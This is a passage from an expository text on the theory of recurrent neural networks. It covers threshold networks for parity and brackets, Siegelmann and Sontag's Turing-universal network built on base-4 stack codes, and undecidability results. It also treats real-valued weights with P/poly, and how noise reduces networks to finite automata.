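Parity needs even fewer than Minsky's four neurons. Let x be the incoming bit, and let neurons a and b follow these rules:

a fires if x + a − b ≥ 1

b fires if x + a − b ≥ 2

The values on the left of each inequality are the current input and the activations from the previous step. The difference a − b is the running parity, 1 if the number of 1s so far is odd and 0 if it is even. With both neurons silent at the start, the input 1, 1, 1 gives:

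| Step | x | x + a − b | New a | New b | Parity a − b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 + 1 − 0 = 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

When a 0 arrives, the sum equals the old parity. If that was 1, only a fires, and if it was 0, neither neuron fires, so the parity stays the same.

At each step, this network applies the two-neuron XOR design from the previous section to the new bit and the old parity. The loop-free counting network needs 21 neurons and 420 connections for 20 bits and cannot take a 21st bit. The recurrent network needs two neurons and six connections for strings of any length, but it takes one step per bit, while the counting network takes two steps in total.

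A single neuron cannot implement the parity automaton, although both have two states. The neuron's next activation would have to be the XOR of the input and its current activation, which no single threshold neuron can compute.

### How many neurons an automaton needs

The same obstacle appears with larger automata. Twenty bits are enough to label a million states, but about 20 neurons cannot implement most automata of that size. Each neuron would have to compute its own bit of the next label with a single weighted sum, which most transition tables do not allow.

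Alon, Dewdney and Ott (1991), in *Efficient Simulation of Finite Automata by Neural Nets*, proved that on the order of n^(3/4) neurons are enough to simulate any automaton with n states, and that some automata need at least on the order of (n log n)^(1/3). The lower bound comes from counting. With two input symbols there are roughly n^n different automata, so specifying one takes about n log n bits. There are at most about 2^(N²) threshold functions of N inputs, so there are at most about 2^(N³) networks of N neurons. For every automaton to have its own network, N³ must be at least on the order of n log n.

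The upper bound relies on a construction Dewdney published in 1977. A million states can be arranged in a grid of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Two active neurons, one for the row and one for the column, then identify the state, so 2,000 neurons replace a million. Finding the next state is the difficult part. The neuron for row 7, for instance, must fire for exactly those cells whose states lead to row 7, and these cells may be scattered anywhere in the grid. One or two threshold neurons can detect a set of cells if the cells all lie in one row, all lie in one column, or all lie in different rows and columns. Dewdney showed that about 2k such sets can cover any k² cells. Adding up the detectors for all rows and columns gives the exponent 3/4.

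In 1995 Piotr Indyk closed the gap between the bounds. According to Cotterell and colleagues, he used four coordinates instead of two to reduce the number of neurons to order √n, and proved that some automata need that many. The square root is plausible because N neurons have about N² connections in which to store a table whose size is proportional to n. Ignoring constant factors, an automaton with a million states takes a thousand neurons, compared with two million in Minsky's construction. These smaller networks need several steps for each input symbol, whereas Minsky's needs one.

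*Energy Complexity of Recurrent Neural Networks* describes a further trade-off, between energy and time, for networks of this optimal size. It measures energy as the number of neurons that fire at the same time. A network of s neurons can keep this number as low as the order of log s, but then takes on the order of s/log s steps to process each bit.

All these bounds concern the worst case, and many useful automata need far fewer neurons. A chain of 20 delay neurons, for example, stores the last 20 bits of its input, which would take a finite automaton more than a million states. Alon and colleagues found that under mild restrictions on the network's local structure, which they consider almost unavoidable in practice, the worst case rises to a number of neurons proportional to n.

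### Brackets, and where more memory can come from

The method used in the parity network can also count brackets. Three neurons with thresholds of 1, 2 and 3 each receive the same sum, which is the number of them now firing, plus 1 for an opening bracket or minus 1 for a closing one. The number that fire next equals the number of open brackets, up to three. At depth two, for example, the first two neurons fire and the third does not. A fourth neuron can register any closing bracket that arrives when none is open.

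The network fails at depth four. When the fourth opening bracket arrives, all three counting neurons are already firing, so nothing changes. Three closing brackets then turn them all off, and the network accepts a string with four opening brackets and three closing ones.

Adding neurons can raise the nesting depth at which a threshold network fails to check balanced brackets, but no finite number is enough for every depth, for the same reason that no finite automaton can match any number of *a*s with as many *b*s. A network of N threshold neurons has only 2^N joint states, so among the strings of 0 to 2^N opening brackets, two of different lengths, i and j, must leave it in the same state. If i closing brackets follow each, the first string is balanced and the second is not, but the network gives the same answer to both.

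How much this matters depends on the purpose. Matching brackets to depth d takes only d + 2 states, one for each depth from 0 to d and one for errors, and people don't write formulas a million levels deep. Rabin and Scott, in *Finite Automata and Their Decision Problems*, thought that finite automata approximate physical machines better than Turing machines do, and that the extra functions a Turing machine can compute rarely come up in practice. An engineer with a fixed task can often agree. But a theory of general procedures, which work at every depth on the same machine, needs memory that can grow.

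There are three ways to provide unlimited memory. One is to attach a tape, as in the 1943 paper. Kleene suggested thinking of a Turing machine as a finite automaton that stores information in its environment and retrieves it later, and the trained networks of Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion use a grid in this way. Another is to add neurons during the computation, or to start with infinitely many. Siegelmann considers infinite networks less interesting as models of computation because every neuron is a processor, so they have unlimited processing power as well as unlimited memory.

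A network can also have a fixed number of neurons but activations with unlimited digits. Replacing threshold neurons with saturated-linear units is not enough. If the inputs, starting activations and weights are all whole numbers, every sum is too, and the unit clips it to 0 or 1, so the network is still a finite automaton. With fractions as weights, the digits of a single activation can hold a whole tape. This additional power makes it harder to check whether a network matches a given automaton. For a threshold network, an algorithm can work through the finitely many joint states of the two. Marzouk and de la Higuera proved that no algorithm can perform this check for every recurrent language model with exact fractions and rectified linear units, which output their weighted sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise.

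## How Siegelmann and Sontag made a fixed network run any program

In a 1987 doctoral thesis on language processing, Jordan Pollack described a "neuring machine" (short for "neural Turing"), a network with a fixed number of units that can compute anything a Turing machine can. Some of its units were threshold neurons, which formed the finite control. The others output their weighted sums unchanged and stored the tape in the digits of those values. Pollack's units could also multiply activations, whereas ordinary units only add weighted signals.

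Multiplication is the obvious way to let a control unit act on stored data. Suppose a unit holds a number q that should change to a new value only if a control bit r is 1. The formula r × (new value) + (1 − r) × q does this, but it multiplies one activation by another. Pollack conjectured that a universal network needs such products. Siegelmann recalls in *Foundations of Recurrent Neural Networks* (1993) that many researchers accepted the conjecture for a time, and that it was their main reason for using networks with products. If the conjecture were true, ordinary recurrent networks would be weaker than standard models of computation.

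Siegelmann and Sontag refuted the conjecture in 1991 with a network that only adds. Their 1992 paper gives a faster construction and a full proof.

### What the theorem says

The network has finitely many saturated-linear units and never multiplies one activation by another. The weights and the constants in the sums are rational numbers, and every activation starts at 0. In the 1992 version, the input arrives on a data line, one bit per step. A second line carries a 1 for as long as the input lasts, to distinguish a 0 from no input. Two of the units serve as output lines in the same way, one carrying the data and the other marking when it is present.

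The theorem is that if a Turing machine computes a function from binary strings to binary strings, even one that is undefined for some strings, then some network of this kind computes it too. The network eventually outputs the function's value for each string that has one. If the function is undefined for a string, the network's second output line stays at 0 forever.

Conversely, a Turing machine can easily simulate such a network. Since the weights are fractions and the inputs are bits, every activation is a fraction that the machine can calculate exactly. Siegelmann points out that the simulation takes only polynomially longer than the network does. Networks with fractional weights can therefore solve in polynomial time exactly the problems that Turing machines can, the class called P. On Pollack's question, Siegelmann and Sontag conclude from this that networks with products are equivalent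 to networks without them, up to a polynomial difference in time.

The weights are simple. For one version of the proof, Siegelmann needs only fractions with numerators from −4 to 8 and denominators from 1 to 4. The network needs unlimited precision only in its activations.

### Two stacks in place of a tape

A Turing machine changes its tape only at the head, so two stacks can replace the tape. A stack is a pile of symbols where one can only push a new symbol onto the top, pop the top symbol off, or read the top symbol. The left stack holds the cells to the left of the head, with the nearest on top. The right stack holds the cell under the head and everything to the right of it.

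Suppose the tape holds 0, 1, 1, 0 and the head is on the third cell. The left and right stacks each hold 1, 0, listed from the top. The machine reads the 1 under its head, replaces it with a 0 and moves one cell to the right. This pops the 1 off the right stack and pushes a 0 onto the left one, so the left stack becomes 0, 1, 0 and the right stack becomes a single 0. A move to the left transfers a symbol from the left stack to the right one.

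Each stack becomes a fraction between 0 and 1, written in base 4. The first digit after the point stands for the top symbol, the second for the symbol below it, and so on. The digit 1 stands for the symbol 0, the digit 3 for the symbol 1, and an empty stack is the number 0. A stack with 1 on top of 0 has the digits 3 and 1, so its code is 3/4 + 1/16 = 13/16.

With this code, all the stack operations are weighted sums, with clipping where necessary. Write clip(v) for the output of a saturated-linear unit whose weighted sum is v, q for the code of the stack, and I for the symbol that the machine pushes or pops:

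| Operation | Formula | Result for the stack 1, 0 (q = 13/16) |
|---|---|---|
| Read the top | clip(4q − 2) | clip(5/4) = 1 |
| Check for symbols | clip(4q) | clip(13/4) = 1, so not empty |
| Pop | 4q − 2I − 1 | 13/4 − 2 − 1 = 1/4 |
| Push | q/4 + I/2 + 1/4 | 29/64 for I = 0, 61/64 for I = 1 |

Multiplying by 4 moves every digit one place to the left, and subtracting 2I + 1 removes the digit that has crossed the point. Dividing by 4 moves every digit one place to the right, which makes room for a new one. In the example, the right stack goes from 13/16 to 1/4, the code of a single 0. The left stack goes from 13/16 to 29/64, which is 1/4 + 3/16 + 1/64, the code of 0, 1, 0. Reading its top gives clip(29/16 − 2) = clip(−3/16) = 0, which is correct.

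### Why the codes need gaps between them

The network stores bits in base 4, leaving the digits 0 and 2 unused, partly because a plain binary code would not show where a stack ends. In binary, the stacks (1), (1, 0) and (1, 0, 0) all have the code 1/2. Pushing and popping would be just as easy in binary, using q/2 + I/2 to push and 2q − I to pop.

The top symbol is also hard to read in binary. A stack with a 0 on top of nineteen 1s has the code 1/2 − 1/2^20, and a stack with a 1 on top of nineteen 0s has the code 1/2. These codes differ by about a millionth, but a unit that reads the top symbol must output 0 for the first and 1 for the second. A saturated-linear unit's output changes continuously with its input, so the unit needs a weight of about a million to turn that difference into a difference of 1. Each further symbol in the stacks doubles the required weight. Therefore, no fixed set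 of weights can read the top of every binary stack in a fixed number of steps.

In the base-4 code, a stack with 0 on top has a code from 1/4 up to just under 1/2. A stack with 1 on top has a code from 3/4 up to just under 1. No code lies between 1/2 and 3/4, and clip(4q − 2) rises from 0 to 1 entirely within that gap. A second gap, between 0 and 1/4, separates the empty stack from all others. The same gaps recur at every depth, so they remain after any number of pops. Mathematicians call a set with this structure a Cantor set.

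A threshold neuron could read a binary stack, because its output jumps at 1/2. Siegelmann uses continuous units instead because she considers it unreasonable to assume that a physical device can separate arbitrarily close values. The gaps remove this problem only for the top symbol. Two stacks that differ only in their fiftieth symbol have codes that differ by 2/4^50, and the network must not lose that difference before forty-nine pops bring the symbol to the top. The next section explains how rounding or noise affects this difference.

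Other codes with gaps work equally well. Yang's lecture slides *Turing Machines and RNNs* use a separate base-3 number for each symbol of the alphabet. The number z for the symbol *a* is at least 2/3 if *a* is on top of the stack and at most 1/3 otherwise, so clip(3z − 1) is 1 if *a* is on top and 0 if it isn't.

### Switching without multiplying

The stack operations show how to calculate the result of a pop or a push, but the network must also choose between them, and this was Pollack's reason for using products. The choice depends on a control bit r, which is always exactly 0 or 1, and this makes a product with r much easier than a product of two arbitrary fractions. For any q between 0 and 1,

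r × q = clip(q + r − 1)

If r is 1, the sum is q, which the unit outputs unchanged. If r is 0, the sum is q − 1, which is never positive, so the unit outputs 0 whatever the value of q. A control bit of 0 therefore silences the unit, as absolute inhibition does in McCulloch and Pitts's networks.

Siegelmann and Sontag calculate all four possible results for each stack and let exactly one of them through. If the control unit orders a pop while the code is 13/16, the four terms are:

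- no change: clip(13/16 + 0 − 1) = 0
- push 0: clip(29/64 + 0 − 1) = 0
- push 1: clip(61/64 + 0 − 1) = 0
- pop: clip(1/4 + 1 − 1) = 1/4

Their sum is 1/4, the correct new code. Each control bit is in turn a Boolean function of the machine's current state and the readings of the two stacks, and the same device produces it. A product of several bits is an AND, and for k bits it equals clip(sum of the bits − k + 1). Any Boolean function is a weighted sum of such products. Suppose that the network has one unit x for state 5, and that the machine should pop in state 5 if the left stack reads a = 1 and the right stack reads b = 0. The control bit is then x × a × (1 − b), which is the same as

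clip(x + a − 1) − clip(x + a + b − 2)

The construction never multiplies two numbers strictly between 0 and 1. Simulating a Turing machine doesn't require such a product, because the control unit only selects operations on the tape, and bits encode those selections. This is why Pollack's conjecture failed.

### One machine step in four updates

The formulas contain clips inside other clips, so the network cannot evaluate them all in one update. Siegelmann and Sontag arrange the units in four layers, each of which feeds the next, and the last feeds back into the first:

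1. The first layer reads the top of each stack and checks whether the stack is empty. It also copies the state and both codes.
2. The second layer contains detectors, each of which combines one state with particular stack readings. Each stack can read 0, 1 or empty, so nine detectors per state are enough.
3. In the third layer, weighted sums of the detectors give the next state. Four further units for each stack calculate the four candidate codes, and the detectors suppress all but one of them.
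4. The fourth layer adds up the candidates to give the new code of each stack, and passes on the new state.

The network takes four updates to carry out one step of the two-stack machine. A recurrent network cannot keep three layers idle while the fourth works, so all four produce values at every update, but only every fourth set of values belongs to the simulation. Siegelmann and Sontag therefore add a counter of four units that blocks the "halted" signal during the other three updates.

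Each state of the machine except the initial one has its own unit. The initial state is represented by 0 in all of these units, so the whole network can start from 0. Five more units read the input, using the push formula to put each arriving bit on top of a growing code. The last bit of the string arrives first, so the first bit ends up on top. When the machine halts, eleven more units pop the answer off its stack one bit at a time and can then reset the network.

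Siegelmann's thesis defines a small programming language to replace much of this wiring. The language has stacks as a data type, and the thesis shows how to translate each statement into units and weights. The proof that networks can simulate Turing machines is then a program of about twenty lines.

### From 100,000 units to nine

The 1991 network was much larger and slower because it used a different kind of stack. Its three stacks contain only 1s, so each represents a whole number s, coded as s binary 1s after the point. Three such counters can simulate any Turing machine, and the formulas are even simpler, since q/2 + 1/2 adds one and 2q − 1 subtracts one. But a string of 20 bits can become a number as large as a million. To remove one bit, the machine has to halve that number, which it can do only by counting down. Siegelmann and Sontag later noted that this causes an exponential slowdown.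 They described their bound of 100,000 units as far more than necessary.

With two binary stacks, a machine with s states needs 12s + 50 units. The 12 units per state are nine detectors and a copy of the state in each of the other three layers. To make the network universal, Siegelmann and Sontag started from a universal Turing machine by Marvin Minsky with seven states and four tape symbols. Claude Shannon's method for trading symbols for states turns it into a machine with two symbols and 63 states, and a similar argument for two stacks gives s = 84. The universal network therefore has 12 × 84 + 50 = 1,058 units, of which about 760 are detectors.

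In the 1995 journal version, Siegelmann and Sontag reduced the universal network to 886 units. They also proved that a network can simulate a machine with any number of stacks in "real time". They use "real time" to mean one network update per machine step, excluding input and output time, rather than a fixed number of steps per input symbol.

The two results concern different networks, although people often quote them together. The 886-unit network, whose count appears in Siegelmann's thesis, has two layers and takes two updates per machine step. It saves layers by reading the top of each of the four candidate codes separately and adding up the readings, rather than adding up the codes themselves. This works because three of the codes are always 0.

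To use only one update per step, Siegelmann has to remove a layer of clipping, so the detectors receive raw readings that may be negative or greater than 1. A single negative reading must then outweigh all the positive ones combined, which requires much wider gaps between the codes. For two stacks, the code uses base 40 and the digits 31 and 39 instead of 1 and 3. The general formula allows up to 625 detectors per state, though not all of them are necessary.

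Later constructions are far smaller. Siegelmann and Margenstern (1999), in *Nine switch-affine neurons suffice for Turing universality*, list a 96-unit network by Pascal Koiran, Michel Cosnard and Max Garzon from 1994 and a 25-unit network by Piotr Indyk from 1995. Their own network has nine units, but these can multiply. Each product can contain any number of bits and at most one fraction, so clip(q + r − 1) can replace the products using extra units. Multiplication therefore reduces the number of units a universal network needs without making the network more powerful.

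The nine units simulate a tag system, a very simple universal machine that works on a string of letters. At each step it removes the first two letters and appends a fixed word that depends on the first of them. If the word for *a* is *bc*, for example, the string *aaa* becomes *abc*. Three units hold fractions that encode the string, its length and the table of words, and the other six hold bits. Tag systems take much longer than Turing machines to do the same computation, so Siegelmann and Margenstern present their result only as a proof of universality, not as a measure of how efficiently a small network can compute.

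### Smooth units

Saturated-linear units are convenient for proofs, but engineers at the time mostly trained networks of smooth, S-shaped units. Kilian and Siegelmann (1996), in *The Dynamic Universality of Sigmoidal Neural Networks*, proved that such networks can be universal too. Their main example is the function 2/(1 + e^(−x)) − 1, which rises from −1 to 1 without reaching either value.

This causes a problem for the control unit. A function that becomes exactly constant, as clipping does, can turn a slightly wrong bit back into an exact 0 or 1, but a smooth function cannot. Even when its inputs are exactly 0 or 1, a smooth unit that computes AND gives slightly different outputs for (0, 0) and (0, 1), although both should be "false". These differences spread to every other unit. If the control unit holds a state for a long time, they gradually corrupt the stored data, and the 1992 construction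 fails.

Kilian and Siegelmann's solution is a machine whose controller has almost no memory. Their "alarm clock machine" consists of several clocks that ring periodically and a controller that sleeps until one of them rings. The controller then acts for a few steps, based on which clocks have just rung, and goes back to sleep. It can delay a clock by one time unit, lengthen its period by one, or halt. The machine stores data in the timing of the clocks. A clock that rings n time units after a reference clock represents the number n, and delaying that clock once adds 1 to n.

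Comparing two numbers is harder because, if their clocks ring far apart, the controller no longer stores the first ring when the second occurs. Extra clocks with a slightly longer period solve this. They ring one time unit later in each cycle, so they gradually pass all the others. When one of them rings at the same time as a clock that represents a number, the controller records this by delaying another clock.

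To build the clocks from smooth units, Kilian and Siegelmann use counters that run up and down continually. A counter with value v is represented by an activation of about B^(−v), for some constant B greater than 2, so each step multiplies the activation by B or by 1/B. The network again switches between the two factors without multiplying two activations together. The slope of a unit's S-shaped curve varies, so a control signal can change the factor applied to a small activation by moving the unit to a steeper or flatter part of the curve.

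The control signals come from units that each have an excitatory connection to themselves and settle at one of two values. When this connection has a weight of 5 and there is no other input, those values are about 0.986 and −0.986. Errors still occur, but they shrink exponentially while the controller is inactive, and the proof shows that their sum over each cycle stays within a small fixed bound.

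The resulting universal network receives the program and its input through its starting activations. One unit exceeds 3/4 if the program halts and otherwise stays below 1/4 forever. Simulating T machine steps can take exponentially many updates. Kilian and Siegelmann call their construction "exquisitely sensitive" to noise and rounding. Some of its weights solve an equation that has no simple solution, though they conjecture that fractions would be enough. The proof works for any activation function with a few general properties of the S-shaped curve, and they conclude that universality may be common among recurrent networks.

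### Questions about networks that no algorithm can answer

Because a network can run any program, no algorithm can decide in general whether a given unit ever reaches the value 1, since that would solve the halting problem. The 1991 paper made this point, and the 1992 paper extends it to the value 0. The argument for 0 uses a network that simulates a program and has a unit that switches from 0 to 1 when the program halts. An added unit starts at 1 and outputs 1 minus the activation of the halting unit, so it reaches 0 if and only if the program halts.

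Siegelmann and Sontag also prove that no algorithm can decide, for every saturated-linear network without inputs and every starting point, whether the activations ever stop changing. This matters for a kind of memory that John Hopfield made popular in the 1980s. The user sets the activations to an incomplete or damaged pattern and lets the network run until it settles, and the final activations are the retrieved pattern. Because of the proof, no general method can predict whether a saturated-linear network used this way will settle. For smooth units, Kilian and Siegelmann conclude that there is no computable limit on how long a network may run before it produces its answer.

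These results concern all networks of a type at once. Many individual networks settle quickly, and one can often prove it. Decidability also depends on the type of unit. Both questions are decidable for threshold neurons, because the network has only finitely many joint states. The first question also seems to be decidable for units that output their weighted sum without clipping, although this depends on a conjecture in number theory that goes back to work by Thoralf Skolem. A saturated-linear unit resembles a combination of the two, since it is linear in the middle and constant at both ends. Siegelmann and Sontag find it remarkable that the combination is undecidable when neither part appears to be.

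### Buying accuracy with time

The 1992 network computes functions of strings. Universal approximation theorems concern functions of real numbers, and they give a new, usually larger network for each smaller error. In June 2026, Abadie, Hutter and Bölcskei proved in *Recurrent neural networks approximate continuous functions* that a single recurrent network can reach any accuracy. For every continuous function f on the interval from −1 to 1, there is a network with fixed weights that receives x once, at the start, and whose output approaches f(x) as it keeps running. The largest error over the interval shrinks to zero.

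The network consists of at most 5,320 rectified linear units, whatever the function f, and only the weights depend on f. The weights have to be arbitrary real numbers because there are uncountably many continuous functions but only countably many networks of a given size with rational weights.

This does not follow from the results of the 1990s, which showed that recurrent networks can simulate Turing machines. A Turing machine can calculate all the familiar functions of a real number x to any accuracy if it receives enough digits of x, but a network simulating the machine must first get x onto the simulated tape. Abadie and colleagues point out that the network would have to turn x into a stack code in finitely many steps. Anything a network of rectified linear units computes in finitely many steps is a continuous function of its input. As x moves from −1 to 1, a continuous function takes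 every value between its first and its last, but the stack codes have gaps everywhere. A continuous function whose values are all stack codes must therefore be constant, and a constant code contains no information about x.

The gaps between the stack's possible values let continuous units read it, but they also prevent those units from filling it with the digits of a real number. This problem doesn't arise in Siegelmann and Sontag's theorem because the input arrives as separate bits or is already encoded.

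Abadie and colleagues avoid this obstacle by never converting x into digits. They give a Turing machine a short list of real numbers, one of which starts as x. At each step, the machine changes the list by taking weighted sums or replacing negative entries with 0. It never reads the list, so it performs the same sequence of operations for every x, and the result remains continuous in x. Its program computes a series of polynomials that approximate f more and more closely. A recurrent network can simulate the combined machine by storing the tape in stack codes, as before, and the real numbers in separate units.

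The time this takes depends on how smooth the function is. For a polynomial of degree N, the guaranteed error eventually halves every 72(N + 1) steps, so for x² it halves every 216 steps. For functions limited only in steepness, the error after t steps shrinks roughly like 1/t, ignoring logarithmic factors, and reaching this rate takes a slightly larger network of up to 6,700 units.

Any network of fixed size needs the extra time. After t steps, the output of a network with m units is a function of x made up of straight pieces, with fewer than (m + 1)^(t+1) corners. Approximating a curve such as x² takes more and more corners as the permitted error shrinks, so any fixed t limits the accuracy. Abadie and colleagues also prove lower bounds on the error for whole classes of functions, assuming a fixed number of units and a fixed limit on the size of the weights. For functions of limited steepness,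 the worst-case error cannot shrink faster than 1/t, so their construction is within logarithmic factors of the best possible.

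## What happens when activations are exact, noisy or rounded

Siegelmann and Sontag's universal network stores a tape in the digits of two activations, so what it can compute depends on how many digits it can use. With unlimited digits, an activation can hold a tape of any length, and a weight with infinitely many digits can hold even more. Noise and rounding limit the number of usable digits, which reduces the network to a finite automaton. In between, an activation can serve as a counter if its number of digits grows slowly with the length of the input.

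### A weight with infinitely many digits

Recurrent networks can compute exactly what Turing machines can if all their weights are rational numbers. In *Analog Computation via Neural Networks*, Siegelmann and Sontag (1994) determined what these networks can compute when the weights may be any real numbers.

A network with a suitable real number as a weight can solve a problem that no algorithm can. With all computer programs numbered in some order, the problem is to decide, given a string of n 1s, whether program n ever halts. There is a real number r whose nth digit in base 4 is 3 if program n halts and 1 if it does not. In the stack code of the previous section, r represents an infinitely deep stack with all the answers in order. A network that has r as a weight can load it into an activation, pop n − 1 symbols and read the answer for program n from the top of the stack. This works for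 every n and takes a number of steps proportional to n.

Siegelmann and Sontag proved that this trick lets networks with real weights recognize, in polynomial time, exactly the languages in a class called P/poly. Siegelmann (2003), in *Neural and Super-Turing Computing*, explains the class with a Turing machine and an all-knowing advisor, who gives the machine extra bits along with its input. These bits must be the same for all inputs of the same length, and their number may grow only polynomially with that length. For example, 10,000 bits of advice might have to serve all 2^100 strings of 100 bits. If the advice could differ between inputs of the same length, a single bit could answer any yes-or-no question. P/poly contains all of P and some uncomputable languages, such as the halting example, which needs one bit of advice per input length. It does not contain every computable language.

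To prove that the networks can recognize every language in P/poly, Siegelmann and Sontag use circuits as the advice. For each input length, a language in P/poly has a polynomial-size circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that gives the right answers. They encode the circuits for lengths 1, 2, 3 and so on, in order, as the base-9 digits of a single weight. The digits 0, 2, 4 and 6 describe the gates, and an 8 marks the start of each circuit. In 022242, for instance, the 0 begins a gate, 22 means NOT, and 242 means that the gate receives its input from the second of the three gates in the level below. Using only even digits leaves gaps between the codes, so continuous units can read them.

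A subnetwork of 16 units shifts through the digits, counts the 8s until it reaches the circuit for the length of the input, and copies that circuit out. Another subnetwork, with fewer than 1,000 units, evaluates the circuit on the input. If the circuit for length n has S gates, the process takes on the order of n × S² steps. One weight depends on the language, and the others are rational numbers.

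Circuits of exponential size can compute any Boolean function, so these networks can recognize every language in exponential time. Most languages need that much time, because the answers for all strings of length n amount to 2^n independent bits, and a network that runs for T steps can use at most a constant multiple of T bits of its weights.

This limit also gives the other half of the theorem, that networks running in polynomial time cannot go beyond P/poly. Suppose we truncate every weight and activation after a certain number of bits. Each step multiplies the error by at most LW, where L is the number of signals a unit can receive, including its constant, and W is slightly larger than the largest weight. After t steps, the error has grown by at most about a factor of (LW)^t. The error must stay below 1/4 for the network to tell an output of 0 from an output of 1, and keeping about t ×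 log₂(LW) bits is enough to ensure this. If LW is 64, each step requires about 6 more bits, so roughly the first 6,000 bits of the weights determine the first 1,000 steps. A Boolean circuit with on the order of t³ gates can simulate the truncated network for t steps.

The network therefore uses only finite precision at any one time. It can compute more than a Turing machine because the correct next digits are available whenever it needs them. This requires a weight whose digits no program can produce. An irrational weight such as the square root of 2 is not enough, because a Turing machine can compute as many of its digits as it needs and simulate the network exactly.

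Weights can also lie between these cases. Siegelmann describes joint work with José Balcázar and Ricard Gavaldà that classifies weights by how much information is needed to compute their first n digits in limited time. Weights that need more information give more powerful networks, with infinitely many levels between P and P/poly. A single weight can store the digits of several others by interleaving them, so the levels cannot depend on the number of real-valued neurons, contrary to Merrill's lecture notes.

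Siegelmann and Sontag prove that letting units multiply activations, or using any of a wide range of other activation functions, makes no difference beyond a polynomial change in speed. They propose a counterpart to the Church–Turing thesis, that no reasonable analog computer is more powerful than these networks, apart from a polynomial difference in speed. The networks probably cannot solve NP-complete problems in polynomial time. Solutions to these problems, such as an assignment that makes a long logical formula true, are easy to check but seem hard to find. If the networks could find them in polynomial time, a hierarchy of complexity classes that most theorists believe to be infinite would collapse to its second level.

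### Whether anything physical could compute this way

Siegelmann considers real weights natural for modeling physical systems. Planets move according to the exact values of their masses and the gravitational constant, whether or not anyone can measure them. Fractions can replace these values in a finite simulation, but the long-term motion depends on the exact ones. Siegelmann compares the idealization to the assumption of continuity that made calculus possible. A Turing machine needs an artificial advisor to reach P/poly, whereas a network only needs real weights instead of fractional ones. Siegelmann and Sontag also offered the model as a possible answer to the physicist Roger Penrose, who had argued that standard computation cannot account for human intelligence.

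*The ARNN model relativises P = NP and P ≠ NP* (Costa and Leong, 2013) quotes the logician Martin Davis's objection that the non-computability of these networks is "nothing more than the non-computability she has built into them". The halting example fits this description, because an engineer could not write down the weight r without already knowing which programs halt.

Siegelmann can reply that nobody needs to write the weight down, since natural constants have their values anyway. But an uncomputable constant is not necessarily useful. A real number picked at random is almost certainly uncomputable, and a network with that number as a weight can print its digits, which no Turing machine can do. We still can't use those digits to work out which programs halt. As Costa and Leong put it, the theorems show that a system with real parameters might behave in ways that no Turing machine can simulate,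 but not that we can program it to solve a problem of our choice.

Siegelmann suggests that a network could learn the uncomputable digits of its weights. It needs only about q bits of its weights to carry out q steps, so it could learn further bits while it computes. But a learning algorithm that runs on computable data produces computable weights. The environment would therefore have to supply the particular uncomputable digits that the network needs.

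In *Why there is no such discipline as hypercomputation*, Davis adds that output alone can never confirm that a machine is printing an infinite, uncomputable sequence of numbers. Observers only ever see finitely many numbers, and every finite sequence is also the beginning of some computable one. This does not show that such a machine is impossible, since output alone also cannot confirm that a laptop would add numbers of every length correctly. We trust the laptop because we understand how it works, so a claim to compute the uncomputable would need similar support from physics.

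Davis (2004), in *reply to Toby Ord re hypercomputation*, quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's distinction between the mathematical study of models stronger than Turing machines and the question of whether such computation is physically possible. Siegelmann and Sontag's theorem belongs to the mathematical study, and Davis's objections do not affect its proof. On the physical question, Siegelmann and Sontag themselves wrote that their work might be "not at all relevant" to how the brain produces thought, because neurons are usually taken to be low-precision devices.

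Costa and Leong also show that a real weight is a restricted kind of oracle, a device that answers questions a Turing machine cannot. An ordinary oracle answers any question in one step, but a network has to extract the digits of its weight in order, so it takes about a million steps to reach the millionth digit. With smooth S-shaped units instead of saturated-linear ones, access is even slower, and the network can make only a logarithmic number of useful queries to its weight in polynomial time.

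### Noise

Physical devices do not keep exact values. The gaps in the stack code protect only the top symbol, and noise far too weak to change that symbol would make the symbols deep in the stack unreadable.

Maass and Orponen (1998), in *On the effect of analog noise in discrete-time analog computations*, proved that any amount of analog noise, however small, reduces a network's power to that of a finite automaton. The result covers noisy neural networks and networks of spiking neurons, and it holds even if a network only has to give the right answer with a probability above one half by a fixed margin. With noise, an input leads to a spread of possible activations instead of a single value. If two inputs lead to almost the same spread, the network cannot reliably treat them differently, and only finitely many spreads differ enough for it to distinguish them. Ben-Hur, Roitershtein and Siegelmann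 (2003), in *On probabilistic analog automata*, extended the limit to a broader class of machines under very mild conditions.

How much of a finite automaton's power a noisy network keeps depends on the noise. If the noise never moves an activation by more than 0.1, a threshold at 0.5 restores every bit exactly, and networks can still recognize all regular languages. Gaussian noise has no maximum, so a disturbance large enough to flip a bit will eventually occur, even if such disturbances are rare.

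Maass and Sontag (1999) proved that analog neural nets with Gaussian or other common noise cannot even recognize whether a string begins with 0. A finite automaton can do this by remembering the first symbol, but in these networks the noise eventually erases that memory.

Suppose that at each step, noise has a probability of at least c of putting the network into a random state unrelated to its previous one. The first symbol can affect the output after r steps only if this has not happened, so changing that symbol changes the probability of acceptance by at most (1 − c)^r. To recognize strings that begin with 0 with an error rate of at most 10%, the network must accept them at least 80 percentage points more often than other strings. With c = 1%, this becomes impossible after 23 steps, and a smaller c only delays the failure. Networks with this kind of noise can therefore recognize only languages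 in which the last r symbols decide the answer, for some fixed r. Siegelmann calls these definite languages and likens them to short-term memory. Parity is not a definite language because it depends on every symbol.

The theorem gives no estimate of how soon a network forgets, and in good hardware that can take very long. Suppose a unit stores a bit as 0 or 1, restores it with a threshold at 0.5 at every step, and is subject to Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. The noise must exceed ten standard deviations to flip the bit, which happens about once in 10^23 steps. At a billion steps per second, the bit would last about four million years on average. No comparable restoration can protect a tape stored in the digits of one activation, because each additional symbol must be encoded in smaller differences. In practice, noise therefore breaks Siegelmann and Sontag's construction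 but hardly affects a well-built finite automaton. Networks without loops don't have to remember anything, and Maass and Sontag give a method for making them robust to noise.

A different kind of randomness can increase a network's power. Siegelmann considers a network whose weights are fractions and whose activations are exact, but which can toss a coin that lands heads with some real probability p. By tossing the coin many times, the network can estimate p and recover its digits. Each further binary digit takes about four times as many tosses, so polynomial time yields only a logarithmic number of digits. The class of problems these networks can solve in polynomial time, BPP/log, lies between P and P/poly. As with real weights, the extra power comes from information already present in the real number.

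### Rounding

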